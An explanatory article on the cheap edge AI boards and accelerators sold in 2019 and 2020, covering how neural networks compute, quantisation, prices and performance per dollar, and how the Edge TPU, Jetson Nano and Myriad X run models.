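# Low-cost edge AI boards of 2019 and 2020 and access to on-device machine learning

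## What does it take to run a neural network outside a data centre?

Edge AI means running a trained machine-learning model on or near the device that collects the data, such as a camera, a phone or a robot, instead of sending the data to a data centre. In 2019 and 2020 Google, NVIDIA, Intel and several smaller companies sold hardware for this at prices an individual could pay, much of it for $60 to $150. Some of the products were single-board computers, which are complete computers on one small circuit board, like the well-known Raspberry Pi. Others were accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. These products could label photographs, find objects in video or detect a spoken command using a few watts of power and no internet connection.

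Owners of low-cost edge AI boards usually downloaded a model that someone else had trained on much larger machines. This division of labour follows from how neural networks work, and it limits what a cheap board can offer.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that uses stored numbers, its weights. The calculation proceeds in layers. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write one layer as

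$$y_j = f\Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\,x_i + b\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the numbers coming in, the $W_{ij}$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant (the bias) and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice of $f$ replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs $y_j$, or activations, become the inputs of the next layer. Almost all of the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total.

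One example is MobileNetV2, an image classifier that Google researchers designed for phones. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and produces 1,000 scores, one for each category of object. The category with the highest score is the answer. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) reported in *MobileNetV2* that this answer was right for 72.0% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The version in PyTorch's *torchvision.models.mobilenet_v2* has 3,504,872 weights.

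MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiply-adds to process one image. Sources differ on whether a multiply-add is one operation or two, which makes published figures easy to misread. PyTorch lists the model at 0.30 billion operations, while the *mobilenet-v2-1.0-224* page for OpenVINO, Intel's software toolkit, lists 0.615 billion for the same work. Chip makers generally count two operations per multiply-add, so the comparable figure for their advertised speeds is roughly 600 million operations per image.

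MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million weights and performs 300 million multiply-adds per image, so it uses each weight about 86 times on average. Weights are reused because most layers are convolutions, which slide the same small grid of weights across the whole image. MobileNetV2 also reduces the arithmetic by splitting each large convolution into two steps, one that filters each channel of the image separately and one that mixes the channels. For an input of height $h$ and width $w$, with $d_i$ input channels, $d_j$ output channels and $k$-by-$k$ filters, the split reduces the number of multiply-adds from $h w d_i d_j k^2$ to $h w d_i (k^2 + d_j)$. For a 14-by-14 input with 96 channels in and out and 3-by-3 filters, the number falls from 16.3 million to 2.0 million.

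Savings of this kind did as much as new chips to let small devices run neural networks. The software library Keras lists VGG16, an older classifier, at 528 megabytes and MobileNetV2 at 14, both with an accuracy of 71.3%. Higher accuracy still requires a lot of memory. The most accurate model on the list reaches 86.7% and takes up 1,310 megabytes.

### Training and inference

Training sets the weights, and inference uses them to produce an output. During training, a program feeds the network an image whose correct category is already on record, measures how far the scores fall short (the loss, $L$), and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

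$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Then it does the same with the next images, many millions of times.

Training a neural network takes far more arithmetic than using it to label one image. PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts* train MobileNetV2 on eight NVIDIA V100s, which are data-centre processors, with 300 passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, or 360 million images in all. *Enabling Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (2022) reports that training takes 2.7 to 3 times as much computation as inference for a group of small networks. If the upper figure holds for MobileNetV2, the full run takes about as much arithmetic as labelling 1.1 billion images, or some $6.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Sandler and colleagues timed MobileNetV2 at 75 milliseconds per image on a single core of a Google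 Pixel phone. At that rate, the training run would take about two and a half years.

Memory is a harder barrier to training than speed. In the same comparison of small networks, training needed 47 to 103 times the peak memory of inference. During inference, a device can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Training has to keep every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them, because the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the error passed back to that layer and the layer's original inputs. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020) found in *TinyTL* that training MobileNetV2 on 16 images at a time takes close to 1 gigabyte. An early Raspberry Pi with 256 megabytes could run the model comfortably but could not train it this way. For inference, Sandler and colleagues calculated that the largest set of intermediate values takes about 400 kilobytes at 16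 bits per number, provided the software treats each block of layers as one step.

A network with far fewer weights can still need almost as much memory for its stored activations. Cai and colleagues found that a wider variant of MobileNetV2 had 4.3 times fewer weights than ResNet-50, a larger classifier, but its stored activations were only 1.1 times smaller.

There is a partial way round this, which is to start from a trained model and adjust only some of it. Cai and colleagues adapted a similar mobile network to tell types of aircraft apart, working on eight images at a time:

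| What they retrained | Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 391 MB | 86.0% |
| The last layer only | 31 MB | 44.9% |
| Biases and small added modules, with larger input images | 65 MB | 82.3% |

A small device can adapt a model to a new task, sometimes quite well, but the original model still comes from a large training run on a large collection of labelled data. Many users may not need to train on the device at all. *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that most industrial and medical applications have no reason to do so, because a developer can collect the difficult cases, retrain the model centrally and send out a new version.

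### The four limits of a small device

Arithmetic speed is the limit that manufacturers advertise. They quote theoretical peaks in GFLOPS, billions of floating-point operations per second, or in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, usually on integers. The Robot Report gives 472 GFLOPS for NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a 2019 board. At 600 million operations per image, the board could process almost 790 MobileNetV2 images a second if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. The phone core above, at 75 milliseconds per image, achieved about 8 GFLOPS.

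A device needs enough memory to hold the model. The Jetson Nano has 4 gigabytes of main memory, while a microcontroller, the very small and cheap processor inside appliances and sensors, has kilobytes. Accelerators often add a small amount of much faster on-chip memory. *AI on the Edge* (Liang, Shenoy and Irwin, 2020) lists 8 megabytes for Google's Edge TPU.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from main memory each second. If a device classifies 30 frames of video a second and fetches all 14 megabytes of MobileNetV2's weights for each one, it reads 420 megabytes of weights a second, and activations add to that total. Convolutions need little bandwidth relative to their computation because they reuse each weight many times. A fully connected layer, which connects every input value to every output value, uses each weight only once per frame, so a chip can easily spend more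 time waiting for data than calculating.

Power, measured in watts, is the energy a device uses per second. It determines battery life and how much heat a small case has to shed. The devices Liang and colleagues tested had power ratings between 0.5 and 10 watts, while a server processor running one of the same image classifiers drew 131 watts.

Much of that energy goes into moving numbers around. According to *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks*, adding two 32-bit numbers on an older generation of chips takes 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a read from on-chip memory takes 5.5 times as much, and a read from main memory takes 711 times as much. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) uses different measurements and compares memory access with multiply-adds instead. One access to main memory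 takes about as much energy as 200 multiply-adds, and one on-chip access about as much as 6. By these second ratios, and assuming one access per weight, fetching MobileNetV2's weights from main memory takes as much energy as 700 million multiply-adds, more than double the energy used by the arithmetic of classifying the image. Fetching them from on-chip memory takes as much as 21 million.

### Storing the weights in fewer bits

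One technique eases all four limits at once. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, typically 8 in place of 32. In the scheme that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, devised at Google, a real number $r$ and its stored integer $q$ are related by

$$r = S(q - Z)$$

where $S$, the scale, is the size of one step and $Z$, the zero point, is the integer that stands for zero. Suppose the weights of a layer lie between −1.00 and 1.55. Eight bits give 256 levels, so $S$ is 0.01 and $Z$ is 100. A weight of 0.537 becomes the integer 154, which stands for 0.54. The rounding error is 0.003.

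The device can then multiply 8-bit integers, add up the products in a 32-bit total and rescale once at the end, which needs simpler circuits than floating-point arithmetic. Jacob and colleagues found that large models tolerate having their weights rounded after training, but small models can lose a good deal of accuracy. They addressed this by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights settle at values that still work once rounded.

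MobileNetV2's 3.5 million weights take up 14 megabytes at 32 bits (four bytes) each, and 3.5 megabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. Android's 8-bit copy of the model, *mobilenet_v2_1.0_224_quant.tflite*, is close to this estimate at 3,577,760 bytes. Only the 8-bit version fits in the Edge TPU's 8 megabytes of memory, which matters a great deal given the energy figures above.

### Reasons to run a model locally

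The delay in reaching a distant server rules out the cloud for some uses, such as steering a drone or a car. Video also uses a lot of bandwidth, so a shop camera that measures queues can send a few numbers over the network instead of the footage. Recordings from a home or a hospital are easier to keep private if they never leave the building. A device that runs its own inference also keeps working when the connection fails.

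### The position in 2018

People had understood these advantages for years, but in 2018 most inference still ran in the cloud or on phones. Sze and colleagues noted in 2017 that Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa did most of their speech processing in the cloud. By contrast, *Machine Learning at Facebook*, by Wu, Brooks and colleagues, reports that Facebook did all of its training in data centres but had already put its inference software on more than a billion mobile devices.

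Nearly all inference on smartphones ran on the general-purpose processor, and only about a quarter of smartphones had processor cores designed in 2013 or later. The graphics processor in the median Android phone had no more computing power than the main processor, and the two had to share scarce memory bandwidth. Phones were also an awkward base for building a robot, a wildlife camera or a sorting machine.

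For those builders the main choice was NVIDIA's Jetson line, which was priced for companies. NVIDIA sold it both as modules, the bare computing part that a manufacturer builds into a product, and as developer kits, boards ready for experiments. In 2017 the Jetson TX2 kit cost $599, and the module cost $399 for customers who ordered at least a thousand. The next model, the Jetson AGX Xavier, was more expensive. NVIDIA's *Major Companies Select Jetson AGX Xavier* listed the 2018 kit at $2,499, or $1,299 for the first one bought by a member of NVIDIA's developer programme, and named the robot maker FANUC and the construction-equipment maker Komatsu among the adopters. AnandTech's *Nvidia Announces Jetson Nano Dev Kit & Board* called even the lower price "massively out of range" for most hobbyists. The hardware site bit-tech wrote that the Jetson family was first aimed at makers and teachers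 but had moved steadily away from them.

Some devices could already run neural networks outside a data centre. Intel sold a plug-in accelerator, the Neural Compute Stick, and Make:'s *New Nvidia Jetson TX1 Developer Kit SE Offers High-Performance AI Computing* announced a special edition of an older Jetson kit at $199. According to bit-tech, Google had designed its own chips for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Units, but at first kept them for its own cloud. In July 2018 it announced a low-power version for small devices, the Edge TPU, which it initially supplied only to hand-picked developers.

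## Which boards came on sale in 2019 and 2020, and what did they cost?

Intel's first Neural Compute Stick, a thumb-drive-sized USB accelerator, went on sale in July 2017. VentureBeat gives its price as $79. By the end of 2020, Google and NVIDIA were selling products in the same price range, and a complete small computer with an accelerator on board cost $59 to $150.

The table lists the main products in order of release. The speeds are the makers' theoretical peaks. Figures in TOPS are for operations on small integers, while NVIDIA's 472 GFLOPS is for operations on 16-bit floating-point numbers, so a Coral board's 4 TOPS did not make it eight times as fast as a Jetson Nano on every model. The power figures for the Coral products cover only the Edge TPU chip.

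| Product | On sale | Price | Memory | Power | Claimed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | November 2018 | $99 | plugs into a computer | no figure | 4 TOPS |
| Google Coral USB Accelerator | March 2019 | $74.99 | plugs into a computer | 2 W (chip) | 4 TOPS |
| Google Coral Dev Board | March 2019 | $149.99 | 1 GB | 2 W (chip) | 4 TOPS |
| NVIDIA Jetson Nano kit | March 2019 | $99 | 4 GB | 5 to 10 W | 472 GFLOPS |
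| Raspberry Pi 4 | June 2019 | $35, $45 or $55 | 1, 2 or 4 GB | 15 W supply | no accelerator |
| Google Coral plug-in cards | October 2019 | $34.99 (January 2020) | plugs into a computer | 2 W (chip) | 4 TOPS |
| NVIDIA Jetson Nano 2GB kit | October 2020 | $59 | 2 GB | up to 10 W | 472 GFLOPS |
| ASUS Tinker Edge R | about the end of 2020 | $220 to $250 (2022) | 6 GB | no figure | 3 TOPS |
| Google Coral Dev Board Mini | December 2020 | $99.99 | 2 GB | 2 W (chip) | 4 TOPS |

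### The releases in order

Intel introduced its second stick in Beijing on 14 November 2018, at $20 more than the first. Brown (2018), in *Second-gen Intel Neural Compute Stick shows off new Myriad X VPU*, put the chip's speed at 4 TOPS in theory and 1 TOPS in real-world use. That difference is a reason to read the last column of the table with caution. He found no published figure for its power use. Intel has since discontinued the stick.

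Google followed on 6 March 2019 with a public beta of Coral, its range of products containing the Edge TPU. Rutledge and Tank (2019), in *Introducing Coral*, describe two ways to get the chip. The Dev Board was a complete computer, with an ordinary processor, wireless networking and the Edge TPU on a small module that plugged into a larger carrier board. The USB Accelerator added the Edge TPU to any Linux machine, including a Raspberry Pi. The Dev Board launched at $149.99 and the USB Accelerator at $74.99, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's Edge TPU Machine Learning Chip Debuts in Raspberry Pi-Like Dev Board*.

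Sources disagree on the Dev Board's launch price. CNX Software's *Google Coral Dev Board mini SBC is now available for $100* puts it at $175, which may be what some resellers charged, since the same site's *Google Coral mPCIe and M.2 Cards for Sale* (2020) quotes "$150 and up".

NVIDIA announced the Jetson Nano on 18 March, twelve days after Coral. The developer kit was available immediately for $99, and the module was due from June at $129 each for orders of at least a thousand (NVIDIA, 2019). The kit had four times the Dev Board's memory and ran a full desktop version of Linux. It had no built-in storage, which AnandTech lists as one of the ways NVIDIA got the price down to $99. It connected to a network by cable unless the owner added a wireless card. A buyer who didn't already own the accessories therefore paid more than $99 for a working machine.

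The Raspberry Pi 4 went on sale in June 2019. Raspberry Pi presented it as a small PC and gave it no neural accelerator, though its main processor was two to four times as fast as the previous model's. It still mattered to accelerator makers because it was an obvious computer to plug their devices into. Simon Long of Raspberry Pi said there were 27 million Pis of all models in use. A Pi 4 with 1 gigabyte of memory and a Coral USB Accelerator together cost $110, $40 less than the Coral Dev Board with the same amount of memory and the same Edge TPU. Raspberry Pi later added an 8-gigabyte version at $75.

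Coral left beta on 22 October 2019. In *Coral moves out of beta*, Tank (2019) announced three cards that put the Edge TPU into a slot inside a computer, and said the Dev Board's module was now sold separately. He also listed nine more markets that Google planned to supply with the board and module by the end of the year, including India, Ghana and the Philippines. CNX Software reported that by January 2020 the shop Seeed Studio was taking orders for the cards at $34.99 and the module at $114.99. The card was by far the cheapest way to get an Edge TPU for anyone who had a computer with a free slot.

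The Tinker Edge R had a longer and messier launch. ASUS built it around the RK3399Pro, a chip with a neural processor from the Chinese company Rockchip. CNX Software's *ASUS Tinker Edge R Pico-ITX Board to Feature Rockchip RK3399Pro SoC* (2019) covered its first showing, at the Computex trade fair in May 2019. ASUS (2020) formally announced the board in April 2020, with 4 gigabytes of main memory and a separate 2 gigabytes for the neural processor. The announcement gave no price and left the template words "DATE in COUNTRIES from PLACES" unfilled.

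ASUS released the Tinker Edge R around the end of 2020, according to CNX Software's *ASUS Tinker Edge R SBC with 3GB RAM* (2022), which found it selling for $220 to $250 in 2022, and a new version with half the memory for $179. The site also found that ASUS's starter guide explained setup in detail but left out the neural processor, and that none of the few reviews online had used it. ASUS did publish an example program that read car number plates, but one step required users to ask their "business representative" for a necessary file. Google, by contrast, supplied more than a dozen ready-made models with Coral, and NVIDIA supplied tutorials and complete projects, a difference that probably mattered to beginners as much as the price.

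NVIDIA announced a cheaper Jetson Nano on 5 October 2020. Its press release, NVIDIA (2020), and its technical introduction, *Introducing the Ultimate Starter AI Computer* (2020), give the price as $59. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA Jetson Nano* reported $54. SparkFun's *Introducing the Jetson Nano 2GB from NVIDIA* offered the kit with or without a wireless adapter, which may explain the lower figure. NVIDIA halved the memory to take $40 off the price. *NVIDIA Gives Jetson Nano Dev Kit a Trim* (Smith, 2020) reports that it also removed a display output and a USB port. The processor and the claimed speed stayed the same.

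Google had planned to release the Coral Dev Board Mini in the first half of 2020. In November, Google's *Coral makes edge AI even more accessible in 2020* (2020) said the board would ship in December. The Mini kept the Edge TPU but paired it with a cheaper main processor. Halfacree, in *Google's Coral Dev Board Mini Promises Full Edge TPU Machine Learning Performance*, calculated that it cost $50 less than the original board's launch price and $30 less than the original's price at the time. The Mini had 2 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the original, but no Ethernet port.

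### Entry price and performance per dollar

NVIDIA's earlier kits had become more expensive over time. The first, the Jetson TK1, cost $192, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA announces the Jetson TK1 dev-kit* (2014). Its successor, the Jetson TX1, cost $599 (NVIDIA, 2015), as did the TX2 of 2017, although AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Jetson TX2* (2017) mentions an education price of $299. The AGX Xavier kit cost $1,299 even at a reduced price. NVIDIA at first limited that price to one kit per developer but later removed the limit, according to its *Jetson Xavier Developer Kit* notice. At $99, the Jetson Nano cost about half as much as the TK1 and a sixth as much as the TX1 or TX2.

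This was a large fall in the price of getting started, but the technology had not advanced to match, because the Nano's chip was four years old. AnandTech identifies it as the Tegra X1, a 2015 design also used in NVIDIA's Jetson TX1 and Shield media player and in the Nintendo Switch games console. For the Nano, NVIDIA enabled only 128 of the 256 graphics cores and ran the main processor more slowly.

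Dividing each product's claimed speed by its price separates the two effects. NVIDIA gave the TX1's peak speed as 1,024 GFLOPS. The other peak speeds come from *Jetson AI for Everyone*, NVIDIA's slides from the Nano's launch. All are for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.

| Jetson model | Peak GFLOPS | Module price | GFLOPS per dollar, module | Kit price | GFLOPS per dollar, kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
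| TX1 (2015) | 1,024 | $299 | 3.4 | $599 | 1.7 |
| TX2 (2017) | 1,300 | $399 | 3.3 | $599 | 2.2 |
| AGX Xavier (2018) | 10,000 | $1,099 | 9.1 | $1,299 | 7.7 |
| Nano (2019) | 472 | $129 | 3.7 | $99 | 4.8 |
| Nano 2GB (2020) | 472 | none | none | $59 | 8.0 |

Companies that bought modules got about 7% more arithmetic per dollar from the Nano than from the TX1 more than three years earlier. In December 2018, NVIDIA had introduced a version of the TX2 with less memory for $299. It gave 4.3 GFLOPS per dollar, more than the Nano. The AGX Xavier, the model hobbyists could least afford, gave about two and a half times as much per dollar as the Nano.

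The first Nano kit gave nearly three times as many GFLOPS per dollar as the TX1 kit, and the $59 version gave nearly five times as many. The modules' GFLOPS per dollar barely changed, so most of this improvement came from how NVIDIA priced the kit relative to the module. But both Nano kits gave less per dollar than the AGX Xavier did at the time. The first was behind the $1,299 kit, and when NVIDIA announced the $59 version in October 2020, Smith's price list had the AGX Xavier at $699, or about 14 GFLOPS per dollar. The Nano's advantage was a much smaller minimum purchase. Someone building a single robot that needed only a few hundred GFLOPS would not have benefited from the better rate on a $1,299 kit.

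Google's products offered more arithmetic per dollar than the AGX Xavier kit, but only for some models. Based on claimed integer speed, the $1,299 Xavier kit gave about 25 billion operations per second per dollar, compared with 53 billion for the Coral USB Accelerator and 114 billion for the $34.99 card. The Dev Board gave 27 billion, hardly more than the Xavier, because its price also covered a computer. The Google figures applied only to models that the developer had quantised and then converted with Google's tools, whereas a Jetson could run models from most common software frameworks without that step.

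### Why the makers sold so cheaply

Part of the makers' stated reasoning was that people would experiment on a cheap board and then buy parts in quantity if an idea became a product. In *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier Module delivers 32 TeraOPS for robots*, Crowe (2018) quotes Deepu Talla, who ran NVIDIA's robotics business, as saying that customers "going into commercial production" bought the module. Talla added that many customers had wanted the TX2 at a lower price. The Nano module extended the range downwards again, to what NVIDIA called mass-market systems, such as home robots and security camera recorders.

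Google designed the Coral Dev Board with a removable module, so that a company could build a prototype on the board and then put the same module into its product. To help companies do this, Rutledge and Tank promised to publish the carrier board's circuit diagrams and offered the modules and cards for volume purchase. Other manufacturers accepted the offer, including ASUS, which announced a Tinker Edge T with the Coral module inside. Google later described the Dev Board Mini as a good way to evaluate the small Accelerator Module, which it had begun selling to product designers.

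Intel (2018) also described the Neural Compute Stick 2 as a tool for testing and prototyping, from which developers could move to production on other Intel hardware. According to Brown, Intel recommended that finished products use a family of accelerator cards, some of which have several chips of the kind used in the stick.

A second stated purpose of the boards was to bring people to the companies' software, most openly at NVIDIA. The Nano and NVIDIA's larger machines ran the same CUDA libraries, the company's software for computing on its graphics processors, so someone who learned on a $99 kit could carry the skill and much of the code to a data-centre processor. NVIDIA counted 30 million makers, developers, inventors and students worldwide as the potential audience, and launched the $59 kit with free courses and a certificate for teachers and learners. Coral ran only models in TensorFlow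 Lite format, the small-device version of Google's machine-learning software, and Rutledge and Tank suggested connecting finished devices to Google's cloud service.

NVIDIA had reason to want more Jetson developers, since it had some evidence that customers grew in number along with them. *Jetson AI for Everyone* counts 200,000 developers in 2019, five times as many as in 2017, and 2,000 customers, six times as many. That is one customer for every hundred developers, so most people who tried a Jetson did not place commercial orders. The growth came before the Nano, when most kits cost several hundred dollars, so it does not show that a cheaper kit would bring in customers at the same rate.

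Journalists guessed, more or less plausibly, at other motives. bit-tech saw the Nano as an attempt to win back hobbyists whom NVIDIA had lost as its prices rose, and Fortune (2019) described it as a product for students, hobbyists and tinkerers. NVIDIA's talk of makers fits this, although the company did not say it had lost them. Smith expected the $59 kit to lead learners to NVIDIA's more expensive products and guessed that the company had schools in mind. The kit's press release mentions students and educators, which nearly confirms the second guess. Tom's Hardware expected Coral to make TensorFlow more popular, which would have helped Google whether or not the boards made money.

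It is harder to tell how much the boards earned. Reusing the Tegra X1 must have helped NVIDIA, since earlier products had already covered the cost of designing it. The Nano kit's price also suggests that NVIDIA accepted a thin margin to recruit developers. The TX1 kit had cost twice as much as its module, and the AGX Xavier kit, at $1,299, about 18% more than its module. At those ratios the Nano kit would have cost $258 or $152. NVIDIA charged $99, which was $30 less than the bare module, even though the kit included a carrier board with all the sockets. The module's 16 gigabytes of built-in storage, which the kit lacked, account for part of the gap. NVIDIA's launch announcement gives both prices but doesn't explain the rest.

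## How do these chips run a neural network on a few watts?

A layer of a neural network needs the same multiplications whichever chip runs it. Chips differ in how much time and energy they spend on supporting work, such as fetching numbers and decoding instructions, and in how many bits they use for each number. Google's Edge TPU reduces both the supporting work and the number of bits, but it runs only certain kinds of model. NVIDIA's Jetson Nano runs almost any model that fits in its memory, but it uses more energy per operation. Intel's Myriad X, the chip in the Neural Compute Stick 2, falls between the two.

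### Google's Edge TPU

The main part of the Edge TPU is a grid of small circuits, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by the heart.

*Balanced segmentation of CNNs for multi-TPU inference* (Villarrubia, Costero and colleagues, 2025) explains how the grid computes a layer. The cells form chains. At each tick of the chip's clock, a cell multiplies its weight by the input that has just arrived, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell before it, and passes the new sum along the chain. The last cell produces a weighted sum of the inputs, which is most of the computation for one output of the layer. Neighbouring chains multiply the same inputs by the weights for other outputs.

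Google has not published the size of the grid. Villarrubia and colleagues consider 64 by 64 cells at up to 480 million ticks per second a well-founded estimate, and it matches the advertised speed if each multiply-add counts as two operations:

$$64 \times 64 \times 2 \times 480{,}000{,}000 \approx 3.9 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

*Google Neural Network Models for Edge Devices* (2021) also gives the size as 64 by 64. But *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes processing engines with several parallel lanes, so the layout may be less uniform than a plain grid.

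A 64-by-64 grid performs 4,096 multiply-adds for every 64 inputs. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 64 times, and the partial sums pass from cell to cell without going through memory. One instruction can also start a long run of arithmetic, whereas a general-purpose processor has to decode a new instruction every few operations. The Edge TPU is rated at 4 TOPS and 2 watts, which works out to half a picojoule per operation, just over half the energy of the 32-bit addition described earlier.

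Real models do not reach the rated speed. Villarrubia and colleagues measured at most 1.4 TOPS on artificial networks made only of convolutions, and about 0.6 TOPS on the best real ones. The grid takes time to fill, and it sits idle whenever data arrives late. Villarrubia and colleagues also suspect that the compiler pads layers with zeros to make their sizes multiples of the grid's. If so, a layer with 96 input and 96 output channels would be processed as if it had 128 of each, and only 56% of the multiplications would be useful.

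The chip has about 8 megabytes of memory beside the grid for the weights, the activations and the program. *Mitigating Edge Machine Learning Inference Bottlenecks* (2021) analysed 24 Google models for small devices and found that, on average, the Edge TPU used 50.3% of its energy to fetch weights from outside the chip and another 30.9% to move weights around inside it. Everything else, including the arithmetic, used less than a fifth.

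### A layer in 8-bit integers

The grid's cells handle only integers, so every weight and activation has to follow the quantisation rule given earlier: real value = scale × (integer − zero point). Take the layer from the earlier example, whose weights have a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 100. Suppose its inputs lie between 0 and 5.10. With 256 levels, their scale is 0.02 and their zero point is 0. An output that depends on three inputs then works out as follows:

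| Input | Stored as | Weight | Stored as | Integer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 | 0.537 | 154 | 50 × (154 − 100) = 2,700 |
| 0.50 | 25 | −0.251 | 75 | 25 × (75 − 100) = −625 |
| 2.00 | 100 | 0.318 | 132 | 100 × (132 − 100) = 3,200 |

The products add up to 5,275. Each unit of this total is worth 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, so the answer is 1.055. With unrounded weights it would be 1.0475.

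The chip then converts the result back to 8 bits for the next layer. If that layer's input scale is 0.04 with a zero point of 0, the chip multiplies 5,275 by 0.0002 / 0.04, or 0.005, and rounds the result, 26.4, to 26. This represents 1.04, which is less than 1% from the exact answer. The chip can avoid fractions here too by multiplying 5,275 by 164 and dropping the last 15 binary digits, which is the same as dividing by 32,768 and rounding down. This also gives 26.

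The drawback of 8-bit integers is that someone has to choose a range for every set of numbers beforehand. If the inputs occasionally reached 51 instead of 5.10, the steps between representable values would have to be ten times larger, and small values would lose most of their detail.

### NVIDIA's Jetson Nano

The Jetson Nano runs neural networks on a graphics processor, which applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. NVIDIA designed this type of chip to draw images, but it also suits the repetitive arithmetic of a neural network. *DeepEdgeBench* (Baller, Jindal and colleagues, 2021) describes the Nano's graphics processor as a single multiprocessor with 128 cores. The cores run at 921 megahertz, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Nano Brings AI Computing to Everyone*. At one multiply-add per core per clock cycle, they would reach 236 GFLOPS. The advertised 472 GFLOPS requires each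 core to do two 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle.

The 16-bit numbers are floating-point, so each one has its own scale. A developer can usually round a model's 32-bit weights to 16 bits without choosing a range for each layer, but the weights take twice as much memory as they would at 8 bits.

The Nano has no large on-chip store for weights, so it keeps them in its 4 gigabytes of main memory, which it can read at up to 25.6 gigabytes per second. The graphics processor shares this memory with the ordinary processor, so a camera image does not have to travel over a cable or be copied before the network can use it. But the operating system and the model compete for the same 4 gigabytes. Antonini, Vu and colleagues (2019) note in *Resource Characterisation of Personal-Scale Sensing Models on Edge Accelerators* that developers have to tune how much memory each processor reserves.

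The 128 cores are programmable, so they can run types of layer invented after NVIDIA designed the chip, or work unrelated to neural networks, such as filtering a radio signal. They can also train networks. NVIDIA retrained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on the board at about 16 images per second, or 3.2 hours for one pass through 200,000 images. The company suggested leaving such jobs to run overnight and using a larger machine for production models.

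### Intel's Myriad X

Intel's chip combines a fixed-function accelerator with programmable cores. *Accelerating AI and Computer Vision for Satellite Pose Estimation* (Leon, Minaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a Neural Compute Engine for the heavy layers of a network, 16 vector cores that each work on 128 bits at a time (eight 16-bit numbers, for example), and two general-purpose processors that coordinate the rest. They share 2.5 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, and the version in the Neural Compute Stick 2 also has 512 megabytes of ordinary memory in the same package.

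The fast memory can deliver up to 450 gigabytes per second, according to an Intel announcement quoted by AIwire (2017). This is about 18 times the rate of the Nano's main memory. Intel's product brief for the chip presents the arrangement as a way to save power, since one unit can use another's results without fetching them from main memory.

Leon and colleagues used the chip to work out a satellite's position and orientation from photographs, dividing the work between its vector cores and its Neural Compute Engine. The vector cores first shrink a 1,024-by-1,024 image to half its width and height. Each core takes a horizontal stripe and copies only a few rows at a time into the fast memory. With one of the resizing methods, each new output row depends on four input rows, but two are already in fast memory from the previous step, so the core fetches only the other two. The Neural Compute Engine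 then runs the convolutions and fully connected layers, while the vector cores handle additions and rearrange data. Intel's software merges almost all of the simple non-linear functions into neighbouring operations, so they add almost no processing time. The complete system, including a conventional program that tracks the satellite from frame to frame, processed up to five images per second on about 2 watts.

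The Myriad X normally uses 16-bit floating-point numbers for neural networks. Its software accepts only models in this format, according to a reply to the user fariver on Intel's support forum. Intel rates the chip at just over 1 TOPS for neural networks, which probably explains the gap Brown reported between the stick's theoretical and real speeds.

### From a trained model to the board

Suppose a developer has trained an image classifier in Google's TensorFlow on a desktop computer or a rented server. The result is a file of 32-bit weights and a description of the layers. Antonini and colleagues describe the steps each product then requires.

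The Jetson Nano needs the least preparation. The developer "freezes" the model, which turns its weights into constants, and can then run it with ordinary TensorFlow. The developer can also optimise the model with NVIDIA's TensorRT. Baller and colleagues explain that TensorRT merges adjacent layers and picks the fastest available code for each operation. For this step, the developer chooses 32-bit or 16-bit precision and sets aside some memory.

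For the Intel stick, the developer freezes the model in the same way and gives it to OpenVINO's model optimiser, along with the input image size and the numerical precision. The optimiser converts the network to Intel's format. A compiler then turns this into a file that the host computer loads onto the stick.

Coral takes more steps because the model must use 8-bit integers throughout. Google Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* describes two ways to do this. The developer can simulate the rounding during training, which Google recommends because it usually gives better accuracy, or quantise the finished model using some typical images. The converter runs these images through the network, records the range of values in each layer, and uses the ranges to calculate the scales and zero points. It saves the model in TensorFlow Lite format, and the Edge TPU Compiler translates as much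 of it as possible into instructions for the chip.

The compiler also plans the on-chip memory. It first reserves space for the program, then assigns weights to the remaining space one whole layer at a time, as Google Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler* explains. If a layer does not fit, all of its weights stay in the host computer's memory, and the chip has to fetch them for every image. Google's example leaves 6.91 of the nominal 8 megabytes for weights. Although the Coral Dev Board is a complete computer, the compiler's current versions do not run on it, so its owner still needs a PC or Google's cloud notebooks to prepare a model.

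The Edge TPU supports about 40 operations and requires the size of every array of numbers to be fixed in advance. When the compiler reaches an operation that the chip cannot run, it leaves that operation and everything after it to the ordinary processor, even if the chip supports the later operations. Google warns that a small unsupported part can make a model ten times slower.

Google's timings make this warning plausible. Google Coral's *Edge TPU performance benchmarks* lists MobileNetV2 as taking 2.6 milliseconds per image with the Edge TPU and 122 milliseconds on a processor like the Dev Board's. If an unsupported operation left the last fifth of the work to the processor, an image would take about 26 milliseconds (0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 122).

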